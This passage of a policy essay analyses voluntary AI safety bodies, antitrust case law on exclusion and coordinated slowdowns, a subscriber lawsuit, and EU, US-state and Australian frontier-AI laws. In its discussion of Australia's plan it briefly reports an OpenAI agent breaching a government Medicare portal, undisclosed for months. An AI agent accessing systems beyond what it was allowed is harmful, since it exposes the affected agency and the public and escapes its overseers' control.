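| Meta | Member | Opposes common standards | Signed | – |
| xAI (also reported as SpaceXAI or SpaceX) | – | – | Signed | Yes |
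| Nvidia | – | – | Signed | – |
| Mistral | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | – | – | – |

Only the three companies planning SAFA appear in every column. If SAFA opened with just those three, it would cover a quarter of the developers in the table, while the FMF and the accord each cover half. SAFA's share would probably be higher if developers were weighted by capability, since the three are among the leading developers.

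Each of the eight American companies has joined or signed at least one of the arrangements, while the French and Chinese companies have joined none. Adding the columns together would exaggerate the coverage. Amazon's FMF membership doesn't oblige it to hire an external auditor under the accord, and signing the accord doesn't give Nvidia access to the FMF's threat reports. The CAISI agreements are voluntary too, and AI Governance Handbook points out that CAISI has no legal power to make a developer submit a frontier model for testing.

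Developers in different countries can still reach agreement. In November Mistral signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, the Canadian developer Cohere and six other companies. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that signatories will permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed. The Paris call therefore includes a developer missing from the American arrangements, but lacks one of the companies planning SAFA. It is also unclear how anyone would enforce the call.

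A Chinese developer would have more reason than Mistral to hesitate about joining SAFA. Joining might mean giving a body of American companies access to its models before release, while Anthropic's chief executive campaigns for tighter controls on the chips that China can buy. A separate Chinese body that recognised the same tests might be easier to set up than a shared membership.

### How long members could hold a capability back

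Suppose SAFA's members build a model that can find and exploit software flaws without human help, and they all agree not to release it. Their restraint keeps this capability out of public hands until they release the model or an outsider releases one that can do the same. The delay is therefore the shorter of two periods:

$$\text{delay} = \min(P, L)$$

Here *P* is how long the members wait and *L* is how long the fastest outsider takes to catch up, counted from when the members could have released their model. If the outsider is six months behind, a three-month wait delays the capability by three months, but a two-year wait delays it by only six months.

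Meta and xAI are both outside the planned body, and either might be closer to the members in capability than the best open model is. But an open release would do more to end the delay, because nobody could recall it and users could remove its safeguards. A company that keeps control of its model can still restrict who uses the dangerous capability.

A pause in development also lets outsiders gain on members, whereas members who only delay releasing a finished model can stay ahead by continuing their research. Amodei has suggested that developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to build the next one. He wants this wait to be compulsory for everyone. The table shows what would happen if only SAFA's members waited three months before each new model, while outsiders continued at their usual pace.

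| Members' lead at the start | After one wait | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 2 months behind | 5 months behind |
| 8 months | 5 months | 2 months | 1 month behind |
| 12 months | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |

Members with a four-month lead could accept one such wait without falling behind, but they would be unlikely to accept a second. In practice, then, the members' lead over outsiders limits how much caution a voluntary body can ask for. A law that also bound Meta and xAI would relax this limit at home, but foreign developers could still catch up.

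Outsiders might slow down as well. Some learn from members' published research or train their models on the outputs of members' models. When members release nothing, outsiders have less to copy, so one that would normally have caught up in six months might need nine. Buying more computing power or hiring members' staff could shorten that time again. An outsider's lag on public tests is therefore only a rough guide to how long it would take to reach a particular dangerous capability.

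Even a short delay can help if people use it to prepare. At the end of November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. According to Ya Libnan, the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. Nine technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, then backed the US government's call for a faster move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, Portfolio reports. Replacing encryption across the economy will probably take years, so with a lead of a few months, defenders could protect their most important systems first, but many others would still be exposed when outsiders catch up.

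## Court rulings and laws on exclusion and compulsory membership

A safety body discourages free-riding by making firms worse off outside than inside. Its members may keep threat reports from outsiders, refuse to deal with them, or expel a firm that ignores the rules. But the members usually compete with one another, so each of these measures is also an agreement among rivals to disadvantage another. Antitrust law exists largely to stop such agreements. In the United States, the main provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which courts read as a ban on agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

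Under the per se rule, judges condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. Most other agreements come under the rule of reason, where judges weigh the harm to competition against any benefit to it. A group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with another firm, can fall under either rule. An excluded firm has a much easier case under the per se rule, and a firm that wins collects three times its losses. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has such a small budget that losing one case could force it to close.

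### Four rulings on shutting firms out

In the early 1940s the Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared their news and agreed not to sell it to outsiders. Its board could admit a newspaper that didn't compete with any member. If an applicant competed with a member that objected, it needed a majority vote of the membership and had to pay 10% of everything AP had collected from the applicant's local competitors since 1900. The *Chicago Sun*, a new rival of the *Chicago Tribune*, applied but was not admitted.

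The Supreme Court held in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) that these by-laws broke the Sherman Act. Newspapers could buy from other news agencies, but the Court thought losing access to the largest one was a serious enough handicap. AP could still choose its members, but it could no longer consider whether an applicant would compete with an existing member or give that member power over the decision. By the same logic, a safety body can turn down a firm that has no security team, but it can't give one developer a veto over another's membership.

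*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned two Dallas securities businesses that had never been members of the Exchange. Harold Silver ran both, and they relied on private telephone wires to member firms in New York. In February 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect the wires. Federal law required the Exchange to regulate its members, and the Supreme Court accepted that this duty might justify some boycotts that would otherwise be illegal. It ruled that the duty didn't justify this one, because the Exchange had given Silver no notice or chance to reply and had refused to explain its decision. A private AI body would be in a weaker legal position, since no statute requires it to regulate anyone.

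Excluding a firm without a hearing isn't always unlawful, however. Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops. Non-members could buy from it at the same prices as members, but only members received a share of the profits, worth about $10,000 a year to one shop, Pacific Stationery. In 1978 the members expelled Pacific without a hearing. The cooperative said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership, while Pacific suspected the members resented its own wholesale business.

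The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that the lack of a hearing did not make a cooperative's expulsion of a member illegal per se. The per se rule would apply only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete. Otherwise a court had to examine the effect on competition. For a safety body, an exclusive benefit small enough to withdraw without much legal risk may be too small to keep a firm inside. The threat of expulsion is strong if customers or insurers refuse to deal with a developer that lacks the body's label, but the body may then control something that developers need to compete.

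*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how an incumbent can use a safety standard against a rival even when the rival is free to help write it. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit (piping that protects electrical wires), proposed that the code approve it, and an expert panel agreed. Makers of steel conduit then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, and paid more than $100,000 for their memberships and expenses. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

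The association's board found that the steel companies had got round its rules without breaking them. A jury nevertheless awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages, before trebling. Allied Tube argued that it had been trying to influence governments, which competitors may lawfully do together. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the association was a private body whose voting members had money at stake. The Court said that technical standards can be lawful when they rest on expert judgement and the procedure keeps interested members from biasing the result.

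### What a lawful safety body needs

A safety body has a good chance of defending an exclusion if it published its criteria in advance and applied them to both founders and newcomers. A firm that fails to meet them should receive written reasons and a hearing before people who don't work for its competitors. In an emergency, such as a leak of confidential threat reports, the body could suspend access at once and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

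The criteria also have to concern safety. One test is whether the body would want the same rule if the applicant competed with none of its members. It would still want secure storage for dangerous models. The FMF's requirement that members support it financially for three years is harder to connect with safety, although a body can reasonably ask those who use its services to share the costs. Limiting membership to firms with frontier models makes sense for sharing confidential threat reports, but it would be much harder to defend if the FMF also issued a certificate that customers demanded.

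*China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, mocked the American proposal for a coordinated slowdown as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Drafting the rules first would probably reassure an American judge, because it is harder to aim a rule at a particular rival before anybody has applied. The better objection is that the future members' competitors did not help draft the rules.

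The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 protects standards bodies that follow similar procedures. Courts must judge these bodies under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government of its work is liable only for the plaintiff's actual losses. To qualify, a body needs openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The companies that take part don't share this protection. A body run by three large developers alone would struggle to show a balance of interests, so the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would have a legal reason to give smaller developers a vote.

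These safeguards make discipline slower and more expensive. A safety body can reduce its legal risk by certifying any firm that passes the safety tests, whether or not it is a member. Expulsion would then do little harm to a firm's ability to compete, but firms would also lose one of their best reasons to join.

### Asking permission to slow down

A body that admits everyone can still break antitrust law if its members agree to offer customers less. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defence because Congress had already chosen competition as the general policy. The engineers would have to ask Congress for any exception.

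*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat an agreement among AI developers to slow down as a limit on output or innovation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic anticipated this problem in his September essay, writing that the government need not take part in talks between laboratories but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

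They may both be right, because some safety work involves no agreement with a competitor. OpenAI can let outside evaluators into its offices without asking Google. It runs a much greater legal risk if it promises Google it will delay its next model.

The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, responded to the essay three days later. According to Thomas of Reuters, he said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes his remark that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". His suspicion has an economic basis, because incumbents can gain from both measures. Regulation can raise the cost of entering an industry, and an exemption can let the companies already in it compete less with one another.

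Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by early October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, which would go far beyond permission for certain conversations. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but also propose a structure for safety talks.

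Other officials thought an exemption unnecessary. Stanley Woodward, who leads the antitrust division of the Department of Justice, said that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and offered to meet with any laboratory that had concerns. His predecessor, Jonathan Kanter, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement in which the department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq notes that the statement covers information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, and doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

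The table applies these rulings and statements to what a safety body might do. The levels of risk are rough judgements.

| Joint activity | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Congress for a law that binds every developer | Very low | Competitors may petition the government together |
| Exchanging technical details of attacks | Low | The 2014 statement |
| Writing a common safety test | Low, if the vote is fair | *Allied Tube* |
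| Expelling a member from an optional service | Moderate | *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* |
| Refusing a rival something it needs to compete | High | *Associated Press* |
| Agreeing when to release models or how fast to train them | High | *Professional Engineers* |

A company can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a described plan. This would help with the middle rows of the table. But the letter doesn't bind judges or private plaintiffs, so subscribers or an excluded competitor could still sue. That risk is the best argument for an exemption written into law, and it remains even if former officials are confident that safety work is legal. Miller is more optimistic in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that several existing routes already give the companies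 some protection.

The argument continued in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether antitrust law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection.

### The suit over the September statements

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Each pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow down and that this reduces what subscribers get for their money.

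As evidence of an agreement, the plaintiffs cite the public replies of Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis on the day the essay appeared, and a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They argue that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This argument is very close to the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

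The plaintiffs will find it harder to prove that an agreement existed. Executives who praise the same essay haven't necessarily promised one another anything, and the Sherman Act's ban on joint restraints doesn't apply to a company that decides alone. The plaintiffs could argue that Anthropic carried out the agreement when it delayed training for six weeks, but Anthropic could respond that it would have waited anyway.

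They also have to show a loss, which may be small for each subscriber but large in total. In a hypothetical case, 10 million people pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them. Each loses $12 a year, for a total of $120 million, or $360 million once damages are trebled. A company's lawyers will do a similar calculation before they let it join a body that coordinates releases.

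SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the company, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court has not yet decided whether the companies made an agreement or whether it was illegal.

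Meta and Microsoft are not defendants. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, notes that neither publicly accepted the proposal to coordinate and that Mark Zuckerberg's reasons for refusing closely match the plaintiffs' argument. The suit therefore gives firms a new reason not to join. In the eight-firm model, an expected legal cost of 1 would raise the combined reward and penalty needed for full membership from 1.5 to 2.5.

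Staying outside doesn't protect Meta from every suit. In November four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in a California state court. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, the groups accuse the companies of endangering the public and want a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. Four of the five companies also face a separate suit for allegedly agreeing to slow down. An order in the non-profits' case would also bind Meta, which no voluntary agreement has done.

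### A voluntary code with a law behind it

If Congress required every developer to take the same precautions, as it required securities dealers to join an association, developers wouldn't need an agreement with their competitors. Amodei's September essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, says that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The magazine objects that expensive rules would crush new companies, but private rules that incumbents write could do the same.

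The European Union has both a voluntary code and compulsory duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the AI Act, a provider that offers such a model in the EU must document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most capable models have further duties, including testing them for safety, protecting them against theft and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

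In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so a company outside the FMF accepted detailed safety commitments that Meta, an FMF member, turned down.

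By not signing, Meta gave up a simpler way to show compliance, but it still has to comply. Suppose that in the eight-firm model a law requires outsiders to take equivalent precautions at a cost of *c*′. A member nets 8*b* − *c* + *e*, and a firm that leaves nets 8*b* − *c*′ − *t*, because it still contributes to safety. It stays if

*e* + *t* ≥ *c* − *c*′.

If following the code and complying independently both cost 2.5, even a tiny benefit makes signing worthwhile, whereas without the law the benefit would have to be 1.5. If following the code costs 3 instead, the benefit has to cover only the difference of 0.5. Meta may have made this kind of calculation, so its refusal is weak evidence that it wants to avoid safety work.

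The result depends on enforcement. If regulators catch one violation in ten, the fine must be at least 15 to offset the 1.5 that a firm saves by ignoring both the code and the law. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models only from August 2026, a year after their duties began.

A company can also avoid the law by not offering its model in the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld its Llama vision models from developers based there, citing uncertain regulation. A company that does this loses customers, which makes it less tempting than quitting a voluntary body. Withholding a model also doesn't protect Europeans if someone outside the EU misuses it against them.

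### Firms that state and Australian laws reach

American states have made their own rules without a federal law. These rules and Australia's proposal apply to companies that never agreed to them, but they differ in how they define the companies they cover.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI act, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
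| California's training-data law, in force since January 2026 | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use, whatever their size | Public summaries of training data |
| Illinois's audit law | Large developers, whether or not they belong to a body | Independent audits |
| Australia's proposal of November 2026 | All frontier AI companies that wish to operate there | Security, evaluations, published frameworks and incident reports |

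California's frontier AI act adds the penalty that the FMF lacks. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and report any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. This makes it harder for xAI to free-ride and for the FMF's own members to shirk. But $1 million is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so the act probably relies on embarrassment and the threat of repeated penalties to deter violations.

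Under the revenue threshold, a developer that earns $400 million and trains a very dangerous model has lighter duties than a richer competitor with a safer one. A threshold based on sales could also miss a small but very dangerous firm, like E in the explosives example. The training-data law covers smaller developers because it has no such threshold, but a summary of training data shows little about how well a company protects its models.

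Illinois goes further by requiring audits of large developers, including those that never signed the White House accord, and a company can't escape the requirement by withdrawing its signature. But the audits could be as disappointing as Responsible Care's compulsory certification if auditors mostly check that a company has the right documents.

Australia's plan followed an incident involving an OpenAI agent. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that the agent breached a government Medicare portal in June 2026 and that the government didn't learn of it until September. OpenAI was a voluntary member of the FMF throughout, but its membership did nothing to bring the breach to light. The FMF's agreement lets members warn one another but doesn't require them to tell a victim.

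On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, admit independent evaluators, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and adapt when the standards change. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". The proposal would cover Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek as well as SAFA's planners, if they count as frontier companies operating in Australia.

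That condition could exclude many cases. The government hasn't said whether it will define frontier companies by computing power, capability, revenue or something else. It is also unclear whether a developer with no Australian office would count as operating in the country if it published an open model that Australians downloaded. The government hasn't decided the size of the penalties and doesn't expect to introduce the legislation until 2027. Until then, if an AI system attacks an Australian agency, the agency may still have to rely on the developer to tell it.

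Compulsory reports may also be less candid than voluntary ones, because a company that admits a mistake gives the regulator evidence against itself. INPO kept its evaluations confidential for a similar reason. A parliamentary committee recommended wider limits on how the government could use information that a company volunteers about an incident. The government has agreed to explore such protections, but its announcement of the six duties didn't include them.
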